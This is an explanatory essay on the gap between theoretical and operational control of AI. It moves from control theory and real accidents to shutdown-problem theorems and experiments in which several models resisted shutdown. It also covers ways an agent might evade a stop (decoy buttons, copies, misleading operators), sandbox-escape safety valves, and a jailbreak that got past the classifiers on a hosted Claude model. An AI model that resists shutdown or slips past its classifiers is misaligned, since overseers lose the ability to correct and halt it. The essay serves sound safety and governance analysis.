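# Theoretical and operational controllability in AI safety arguments

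## What it means to be able to control a system

In AI safety, controllability is people's capacity to keep an AI system within safe limits, or to bring it back when it leaves them. People often argue that a system is safe because its developers could switch it off, watch what it does, inspect its internal workings or recall it from its users, so a dangerous fault need not end in disaster. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how long the remedy takes, what it costs, who knows enough to start it and who has the authority to do so. The same problem is easier to see in much simpler machines.

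*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting dangerous machines, takes an escalator as the simplest case. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, on the Boston transit network. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. A marked button beside the escalator would have stopped it. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, though two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked by before anyone called the emergency services. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

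If someone had asked an engineer the day before whether a rider could stop that escalator, the engineer would have correctly said yes, but the answer would have been a poor guide to what happened. Two terms separate the senses of "could". A system has *theoretical controllability* if some available action would keep it safe or make it safe again, ignoring limits on time, cost, knowledge and authority. It has *operational controllability* if identifiable people can take that action before the harm becomes irreversible, with a stated reliability. These terms are descriptive, and no field uses the pair as established technical vocabulary. Engineers give "controllability" on its own a precise mathematical meaning, and writers on law and governance draw their own distinctions.

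The reliability clause matters because it rules out a loose reading of "can". Each rider at Davis station was physically able to press the button, so on that reading the escalator was under control throughout. A safety argument needs evidence of how often people in that position do press the button, and how soon.

By definition, operational controllability implies theoretical controllability, because if identifiable people can take an effective action in time, then an effective action exists. A system that is uncontrollable in theory is therefore also uncontrollable in practice, since no amount of money, staff or legislation will help if no action would work. But a system can be controllable in theory without being controllable in practice, as the escalator shows.

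A failure in practice also doesn't show that control was impossible in theory. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Mans Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and another rider hit the emergency stop. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Between the two incidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders that they could press the button. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since the rider might have acted anyway. But pressing the button would have been effective in both incidents, and someone did it in time only in the second.

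### What control theory proves

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, gave it a definition of controllability in 1960. Kalman describes the condition of a system at any moment by a list of *n* numbers, the state *x*, and lets an operator push on it with an input *u*. In the basic case the state changes according to

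x′ = Fx + bu,

where x′ is the rate of change of *x*, the matrix *F* describes how the system moves by itself, and the vector *b* describes where the input pushes. A state is controllable if some input signal brings it to zero, the desired condition, in a finite time. The system is completely controllable if that holds for every state.

By Kalman's test, the system is completely controllable exactly when the *n* vectors b, Fb, F²b and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹b are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. This is called the "rank condition" because a matrix with these columns then has full rank. The vector *b* is the direction in which the input pushes directly. The vector Fb is where the system's own motion carries that push, and each further vector follows the push one step on. If together they span all *n* dimensions, the input can move the system to any state.

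One of Kalman's examples fails the test. A single input drives two quantities that behave identically when left alone:

x₁′ = −x₁ + b₁u and x₂′ = −x₂ + b₂u.

The input has no effect on the combination b₂x₁ − b₁x₂, because it contributes b₂b₁u − b₁b₂u, which is zero, to the combination's rate of change. This holds however hard an operator pushes, even beyond what the equipment allows. Controlling this combination is therefore impossible in theory, and so also in practice.

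Passing the test establishes much less, because the definition requires only that a suitable input exist. It does not limit the size of the input or the time the steering takes, and it does not require anyone to know the state or work out the right input. Kalman noted in the same paper that once the input has a maximum size, the controllable states form only a bounded set in the directions in which the system diverges without input.

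The one-dimensional case shows where the boundary lies. Let *x* be the size of a problem, with zero meaning safe, and suppose that

x′ = λx + u, with λ > 0 and |u| ≤ U.

Left alone, the problem *x* grows exponentially at rate λ, and the operator can push back with a force of at most *U*. The system passes Kalman's test whatever the values of λ and *U*, because the input acts directly on its only variable. But if *x* is positive and the operator pushes back as hard as possible (u = −U), then x′ = λx − U, so the problem shrinks only while x < U/λ. At x = U/λ, full effort holds it steady, and above that it grows whatever the operator does. The same argument applies to negative values, so an operator can bring the system back to zero only if |x| < U/λ. Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues give the same boundary in *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*,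 using units in which the maximum input and the limit both equal one.

The boundary implies a deadline. A problem that starts at size x₀ and meets no resistance has grown to x₀e^(λt) after time *t*. It reaches U/λ at

t = (1/λ) ln(U/(λx₀)),

and action must begin before then. Call this moment the *intervention deadline*: the latest moment at which an action still prevents irreversible harm.

Suppose the problem doubles every hour, and the available means can control it only while it is smaller than 64 times its initial size. It reaches that size after six doublings, so the deadline for acting is six hours away. The equation also gives how long full effort would take to bring the problem back to zero, which rises steeply as the deadline approaches.

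| Full effort begins after | Size of the problem by then | Time needed to bring it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1 | about 1½ minutes |
| 3 hours | 8 | about 12 minutes |
| 5 hours | 32 | 1 hour |
| 5 hours 54 minutes | about 60 | almost 4 hours |
| 6 hours | 64 | never |

Doubling the means raises the limit to 128 times the starting size, which allows one more doubling and so adds one hour. Multiplying the means by a thousand adds about ten hours. Halving the growth rate helps far more than doubling the means. With the original means, the limit is again 128 times the starting size, but each doubling takes two hours, so the deadline moves from six hours to fourteen. On these assumptions, an organisation preparing for trouble would do better to spend its money on slowing growth than on increasing its means of control.

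Even inside the recoverable region, recovery depends on the controller. Favez and colleagues simulated four controllers on a system with one runaway quantity and one that settles by itself. All four started from the same point in that region, where some input could still bring the system to rest. Three controllers succeeded. The fourth, a standard design that reacts to both quantities at once, did not produce such an input, so the runaway quantity crossed the limit and the system diverged.

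Real incidents are more complicated than this equation in three ways, all of which make the operator's position worse. Growth may come in jumps. Some harms happen all at once, leaving no interval to measure. The equation also leaves out the possibility that the system responds to the operator's efforts. Perez points out that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a capable enough AI system could model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it.

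### Limits in working machines

In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published later, Stein (2003) warned control engineers that their profession's taste for abstract theorems was hiding the physical limits of dangerous machines. Karl Åström, who introduced the printed version, recalled young researchers saying they had believed that "controllability and observability were the only things that mattered".

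Stein's central fact, derived above, is that no controller with limited force can recover an unstable system from every state. This is also true when the limit is on how fast the force can change. Balancing a broomstick on the hand shows the effect of speed. A long stick is easy to balance, a shorter one is harder, and a very short one is impossible because it falls faster than a person can see, think and move.

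The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that in some conditions a small upset in its pitch would double in roughly an eighth of a second. Several design teams worked on its controls with advanced mathematical tools, and discovered only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable for their hardware. Stein's rule of thumb is that the equipment should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. For the X-29 the ratio was under seven, and it flew only because the usual safety margins were relaxed for it. It completed its test programme without incident, but the Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable, crashed on landing in 1989 when its control surfaces could not move as fast as its control software commanded.

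Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor, though Stein calls the account very simplified. The reactor was unstable at low power: more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the night of the accident, the operators were running the reactor at 200 megawatts with six to eight control rods in the core, although the rules required thirty. They had also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When their test began and steam built up, the control system drove in every available bank of rods at maximum speed. Stein judges that this applied too little control authority, too slowly. Power rose to perhaps a hundred times the rated level.

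The growth rate was unremarkable. Stein compares it to that of a ten-foot broomstick, and people can balance long sticks by hand. Stein argues that if the automatic circuits had still been connected, there would have been time to shut down the reactor and save the plant, even late in the sequence. Stein blames the designers as well as the operators, because the designers relied on a written rule against low-power running and did not insist on hardware to enforce it.

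### The intervention chain

Any stop or correction consists of several steps, and the physical act is only one of them. Somebody has to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular system, decide what to do, authorise the action, carry it out, and verify that it worked. Call this sequence the *intervention chain*. It succeeds if

t(detect) + t(attribute) + t(decide) + t(authorise) + t(carry out) + t(verify) < T,

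where *T* is the time from the start of the problem to irreversible harm. Verification belongs in the sum because a stop that silently failed is no stop, and people who find this out after *T* cannot try again. The inequality is stricter than necessary where the action itself holds the harm back while it is under way. In the growth example, only the steps that precede full effort have to fit into the six hours.

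In an invented timeline for that example, detection takes two hours, attribution an hour and a half, the decision one hour and authorisation another. The operators begin full effort after five and a half hours and win nearly two hours later. If the person who must sign is asleep and takes an extra hour to reach, the operators lose, even though the machine and the means available to them are the same.

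A chain's reliability matters as well as its duration. If each of the six steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 74 percent of the time. Average durations can also mislead, because a team that usually finishes in four hours but sometimes needs eight will sometimes miss a six-hour deadline.

At Davis station, most steps in the chain were trivial, but the chain failed at the decision to press the stop button. The danger and its source were obvious, and pressing the button took one finger. Any member of the public may press it, according to a transit authority statement quoted in Elevator World.

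Trained professionals, like untrained passers-by, can fail to use the control they have. An airline pilot whose aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise badly placed for landing is required to abandon the approach and go around, and has the controls, training and authority to do so. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which only about 3 percent of such unstable approaches ended in a go-around.

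### Authority, evidence and knowledge

The steps before the physical act depend on institutions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Institutional control depends on technical control but cannot guarantee it, and technical control protects nobody without institutional control. The paper adds that, for irreversible decisions, control is meaningful only if it comes before the point of no return.

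This division differs slightly from the one between theory and practice. Technical control concerns what people can actually do, so a shutdown mechanism that works too slowly would pass the theoretical test but fail the technical one. Operational controllability requires both kinds of control to work together, and quickly enough.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also require in their definition that somebody be accountable for failing to act. The definition of operational controllability leaves this out, but the escalator example suggests why it might matter. Perez observes that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible afterwards to hold anyone responsible for how it was used. It is unclear whether the prospect of blame would have made a rider act at five in the morning. The case for accountability is stronger in organisations, because their staff have assigned duties and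 can rehearse them. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact", and ask for a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation.

In Perez's own scheme, stopping a system has four aspects. *Technical affordances* are what people can interrupt, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. *Interruption authority* is who may interrupt it. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies interrupting it, and *epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts in making or contesting that judgement. A kill switch addresses only the technical affordances, as does the European Union's requirement that high-risk AI systems have a "stop" button or similar procedure.

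These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone present can see an accident, use common sense, and press the stop button. But an emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Letting anyone stop a system also lets people misuse the stop, so someone has to decide whether to risk needless stops or accidents that nobody stops in time.

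Shutting down a chemical plant is itself dangerous. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power abruptly may release them. Qualified operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, at thresholds that technical standards define in advance. This means the worker who notices a danger may lack the authority to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. On a railway, the difficulty is coordination. A passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver must respond to it, and the controllers must account for the trains behind.

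AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, combine these difficulties. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the computers it runs on can each stop part of it. According to Perez, none of them is able to stop all of it, and no single public or private body has the authority to do so. Those with legal authority may lack the technical means, those who first recognise the danger may lack both, and those who profit from the agent have little reason to interrupt it. The evidence for a stop comes largely from the regulated company, and the system may be able to corrupt that evidence. A halt at one point may leave the activity running at another, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. Perez used language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and roughly four out of five were coded as having no stop.

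## The argument that a dangerous AI could simply be switched off

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often point out that anyone can turn a computer off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, responded to a scenario of human extinction by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and then "go about turning these computers off". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat the remark as one version of a wider argument: people would have several checkpoints at which to stop an AI system before it could destroy humanity. They add that Schmidt seems to have changed his position since, and that in 2023 he warned of existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

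Reduced to the off-switch, the argument runs as follows.

1. If an AI system begins to endanger humanity, people will notice.
2. People who notice could switch the system off.
3. If people could switch a system off, it will not cause a catastrophe.

Conclusion: no AI system will cause a catastrophe.

The word "could" changes meaning between premise 2 and premise 3. If it refers to theoretical controllability, premise 2 is easy to accept, since processors halt without electricity, but premise 3 is false, because a working switch prevents nothing until somebody uses it, as at Davis station. Premise 3 is plausible only if "could" refers to operational controllability. Premise 2 is then a factual claim about particular people and a particular machine, and the argument includes no evidence for it.

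Swoboda and colleagues' own reconstruction avoids the ambiguity by concluding only that humans are able to prevent the catastrophe through appropriate decisions at the checkpoints. That may well be true, but it concerns what people can do, whereas Schmidt at least asked what they *would* do. Anyone who takes comfort from the conclusion is also assuming that people will make those decisions in time.

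Some critics of premise 2 argue that a capable system would interfere with the switch. If the system disabled every means of stopping it, premise 2 would be false even in the theoretical sense. Others grant that the switch works and that the system would leave it alone, but doubt that people would use it in time.

### Whether the system would resist

Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in any checkpoint after a superintelligence arrives, since it would by definition plan and persuade far better than people do. Whether a system would use these abilities to prevent its own shutdown depends on its goals, and Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a precise account of when it would.

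Thornley starts from a system that poses no such difficulty. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no representation of its off-switch and no way to affect it, so whether it shuts down depends only on its operators. With an agent that can model its own shutdown and act on the wider world, the agent's goals matter too. Many goals give it a reason to keep running, because, in a line of the AI researcher Stuart Russell's, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (Thornley uses "wants" and "prefers" as shorthand for acting as if one had wants and preferences, and the words have that sense here.)

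The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement is included because developers forced to choose between safe agents and useful ones might choose the useful ones.

Thornley's first theorem concerns a moment at which the agent can influence the button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. To take invented numbers, the agent might put that probability at 50 percent if it does nothing, 10 percent if it interferes to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to bring one about. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

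- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each action and judging the action accordingly.
- It is indifferent to tampering as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it ranks them equally.
- Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
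- Its rankings are consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a better chance of that outcome.

Let *U* be the outcome the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and *P* the outcome it expects if the button is pressed. If the agent doesn't interfere, it gets *P* with probability *g* and *U* with probability 1 − *g*. Interfering to prevent a press lowers the probability of *P* from *g* to *f*. The agent is indifferent to tampering as such, so it values *U* equally whether or not it interferes, and the actions differ only in these probabilities. An agent that prefers *U* therefore chooses the action that makes *U* most likely, which means it reliably tries to prevent the press, while an agent that prefers *P* reliably tries to cause the press.

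This proves that a preference about shutdown leads an agent to interfere with the button. It doesn't show that agents will have such a preference, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents often will. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and never finds two outcomes incomparable, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 it prefers one run to the other, and so has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. A third theorem adds that patient agents will make sacrifices to interfere. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering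 the 101.

To be sure that an agent won't interfere, its designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions. The third looks the most promising, because designers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this could give real assurance. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, but it might still build a decoy button, mislead the operators or create copies of itself that don't respond. Nobody can yet tell whether training has produced a general aversion to tampering or only aversions to the particular tricks that came up, or whether the aversion is strong enough to hold when the agent has a much greater opportunity than any it had in training.

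### What the case for resistance leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but disputes how much it supports. Thorstad points out that an argument about existential catastrophe needs the specific claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, *in circumstances where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe*. Resistance to shutdown in other circumstances might be inconvenient, or even desirable, but it doesn't bear on that claim.

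The usual informal argument that an AI would resist shutdown is based on *instrumental convergence*. Survival helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will probably seek to survive, and so will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds two gaps in this argument. First, the premise is about single goals, but an agent acts on its whole set of goals. An agent that fetches coffee might also give weight to the wishes of the person who wants the coffee, and surviving against that person's orders would serve one goal at the expense of the other. Second, the argument doesn't establish what the agent will do unless it also specifies which goals are in the set, how much each one weighs and how the agent settles conflicts between them.

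The other gap is that a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals, including fetching someone coffee. To conclude that agents would resist shutdown even then, we must assume that they place no value on human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh the end of humanity. Thorstad doesn't claim that these assumptions are false, but they are strong, and the convergence argument doesn't establish them.

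Thorstad answers Thornley's theorem by distinguishing unconditional preferences from preferences that depend on a request. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it when its owner says "drop it". Thorstad thinks Thornley's set-up captures only unconditional preferences, because nobody in it has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, which can lead an agent that favoured survival to favour shutdown instead. It also makes tampering with the shutdown button an act of disobedience, so an agent that cares about human wishes will no longer be indifferent between tampering with the button and leaving it alone. The third assumption then fails, even if nobody has trained the agent to have a special aversion to tampering with the button.

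Thorstad also disputes a formal result by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) that most goals consistent with an agent's training would make it avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The result assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that produces the best behaviour in training. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

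In the experimental study Thorstad considers most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) announced a shutdown to thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

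Thorstad gives four reasons not to extrapolate from this to a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm. It was only one task in one study. Once the models were instructed to comply, the resistance came largely from one model. And researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so a more capable system could replace it, which would be strange if the models had been protecting themselves.

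In later, broader tests reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) examined seven recent models in three software-development settings. Overall non-compliance was 0.8 to 3.6 percent when a model could verify the request and generally higher when it couldn't, and no model complied in every scenario. These results partly answer the complaint about a single task, but not the complaint about catastrophe. That complaint applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones, because an agent that stops during routine programming gives up very little by stopping.

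Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But the off-switch argument is meant to show that a system is safe, so it needs positive grounds for thinking that the system would comply. Thorstad's criticism removes some reasons to expect resistance without providing those grounds. The conditional preferences that avoid the problem raised by Thornley's theorem belong to agents that care about human wishes or treat a request as a warning, and developers would have to establish that a given system is such an agent.

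### Designing agents that have no reason to resist

An agent may prefer to keep running, so designers could try to give it a different preference. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops an older proposal to make shutdown the agent's primary goal. Its secondary goal is to do useful work if it cannot get itself shut down.

The arrangement uses two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a shutdown button just outside it. Any capability that would make the agent dangerous should also be enough to get it out of the inner sandbox. Unrestricted web access is one such capability, so the builders might set up a public web page that shuts the agent down after a single visit, and tell the agent about it. An agent too weak to reach the button continues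 its task, while a dangerously strong one reaches it and switches itself off.

Conitzer doesn't present this as foolproof, and works out what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of capability, a lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system in the range between the two before they try anything stronger. That system must press the button at once, without rearranging the world to make sure it stays off. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. They might instead strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the agent back on, and if they did so every time, the valve would provide no protection.

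The design may also reduce performance, because an agent whose main goal is to shut down could spend its time looking for a way to do so. Conitzer expects a competent agent to give up soon and turn to its task, but notes that a company might reject the technique to avoid even a small loss of performance.

Thorstad's objection about the "safety tax", a borrowed term for performance given up for safety, concerns a different design. Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they would have nothing to gain from a longer one. Thorstad imagines such an agent collecting coins on a small grid. Its run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, which lets it reach an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. The neutral agent in effect chooses between the short run and the long one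 with equal probability, and would do so however many coins the long run offered, so there is no upper limit on the performance it could give up.

This loss occurs only when an agent can change how long it runs, and resistance to shutdown would arise in the same cases. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance is, so the objection is only as strong as Thorstad's case against expecting resistance.

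### Whether people would manage it

Even if that case is entirely correct, and a dangerous system would comply with any clear request to stop, somebody still has to make the request. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem concerns what an agent does after people ask it to shut down, and the answer to Thornley relies on that request to change the agent's beliefs. Most of the intervention chain comes before the request, so Thorstad's criticism applies to the first reply to the off-switch argument but not to the second.

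In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut responds to officials at the British foreign ministry who had asked whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Sourbut treats the system's motives as a separate question and lists six properties that make things hard to unplug.

One obstacle is rapidity. If a system gains power fast enough, people can't react in time, even if they have all the access they need. A pandemic is much slower than an explosion, but it can still spread faster than institutions can respond. For AI, the familiar worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at a rate nobody can predict. Rapidity leaves less time to complete the intervention chain. Sourbut sees no real remedy except to anticipate the danger and build cautiously, and regards faster shutdown mechanisms as a minor help at best.

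Dependence on a system makes the decision to switch it off harder. Banks, power stations and telephone networks are hard to shut down because other valuable things depend on them. Shutting one down does damage, and the people who would be harmed have reason to oppose it. Sourbut asks who the "we" is in "can we just unplug it?", since a system's users, owners and possible victims may never agree. Sourbut expects dependence to be the strongest near-term pressure against unplugging AI, and expects it to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. Conitzer similarly doubts any safety method that leaves the decision to humans, because they may misjudge the system or be tempted to go on enjoying its benefits.

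The other four properties are imperceptibility, robustness, expansion and defence. Imperceptibility delays detection, because people may not notice that a system is gaining power, or may notice but not recognise the harm. Robustness makes the system harder to switch off. Software engineers routinely design services to keep running when some of their machines lose power, and a service built that way will also survive a partial attempt to unplug it. Expansion, by copying or by growth, increases the number of places where people would have to act. Only defence, in which the system acts against those trying to stop it, clearly belongs to the first reply.

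Several of these properties can arise without any resistance from the system, and some are commercially attractive. Sourbut notes that developers who compete for customers have reasons to make their products robust, fast to improve and hard to do without. In such cases, a system is hard to switch off because it is a successful product.

Sourbut argues mostly by analogy. Floods, invasive species and large banks show that each property can make something hard to stop, and a high degree of any one may be enough. The analogies don't show how much of each property a particular AI system has. If a model runs only on computers its developer controls, the machines are known and there are no copies elsewhere. Robustness and expansion should then matter little, though dependence could still matter a great deal.

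## Withdrawing a hosted model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it over a network. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, switched off two hosted models worldwide within five hours of receiving a government order. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

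Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers (a *jailbreak*). According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

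Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the later dates. The main source for the earlier hours of 12 June is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed people on both sides.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
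| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull the model (an official's account) |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down (a company source's account) |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
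| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 back for listed organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. On this account, the order was a reluctant last resort. The company's side describes an ultimatum. Its source told Axios that a "national security threat" was cited on the one o'clock call without explanation, and that Amodei talked with officials after the company had heard that export controls were coming. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic also denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

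The disagreement about timing may be smaller than it looks. Staff could have spent the morning discussing what they thought was a routine bug report, and learned only at one o'clock that officials saw a threat to national security. The alleged refusal is harder to settle. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have taken that as a refusal. Anthropic's public statement that evening played down the finding, which fits the officials' complaint about its attitude but doesn't show that it had declined to fix anything.

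They also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved deploying Fable 5. An administration official replied that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead anyway. Both statements may be true, since Anthropic warned at launch that no developer could rule out jailbreaks.

Anthropic said that the order contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Sacks called the jailbreak grave and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Anthropic's later tests, however, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic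 ran these tests in its own defence, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that assessment work belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said the administration suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it. The published technical evidence favors Anthropic's argument that this jailbreak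 added little to what attackers could already do, but it doesn't address the suspicion about who was using the model.

### How fast the stop was

Amazon's researchers had already completed two steps of the intervention chain by detecting the problem and attributing it to a particular model. The decision and its authorisation took about a day, from Thursday's call to 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Anthropic then carried out the order in less than five hours. Verification is also simple for a hosted model, because anyone can try to use it.

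Nobody can say whether this was fast enough, because no one identified a spreading harm that would become irreversible at a known time. If a hostile group had already used the jailbreak, as some officials reportedly suspected, withdrawing the model would have prevented further use, but the group would have kept what it had learned.

The other conditions also favoured a quick withdrawal. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, and neither model resisted. The episode therefore shows how long a cooperative developer took to withdraw models that did not resist. It is not evidence about uncooperative developers or models that resist, and the method cannot be used on models that anyone can download.

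### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a rule known as "deemed export". The order allowed US citizens and lawful permanent residents to keep their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

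Officials thus got what they had reportedly demanded at one o'clock, but they got it because a gap in Anthropic's records kept the company from sorting its users. If it could have sorted them, it could have obeyed the order and still offered Fable 5, with the jailbreak unfixed, to anyone in America who had the required documents. The government would then have needed some other power to take the model off the market.

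Anthropic had carried out a much narrower stop weeks earlier. Officials had asked it to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Anthropic could do this because it knew which organisations had access. It also barred use of its products from within China. An operator can cut off some users of a hosted service and not others only if it already records, or can compute, what distinguishes them. Anthropic could distinguish its customers by organisation and to some extent by location, but not by citizenship.

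Anthropic could also distinguish users by what they asked for, and this is how the dispute eventually ended. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier fits the alleged danger much better than a test of nationality, because it blocks the behaviour in question whoever asks for it. But it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and it wasn't available on the Friday afternoon. A cruder filter, prepared in advance and switched on at once, might have given the two sides something to agree on before the order went out.

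The breadth of the stop also caused harm. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people defending against them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a ban on foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. The department seems to have recognised this problem, because its letter of 26 June expressly let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

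### Authority, trigger and restart

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

The order's legal basis is less secure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes two difficulties. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. It is also doubtful that answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or code, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that the House passed a bill in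 January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members doubted that existing law covered it. Another company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

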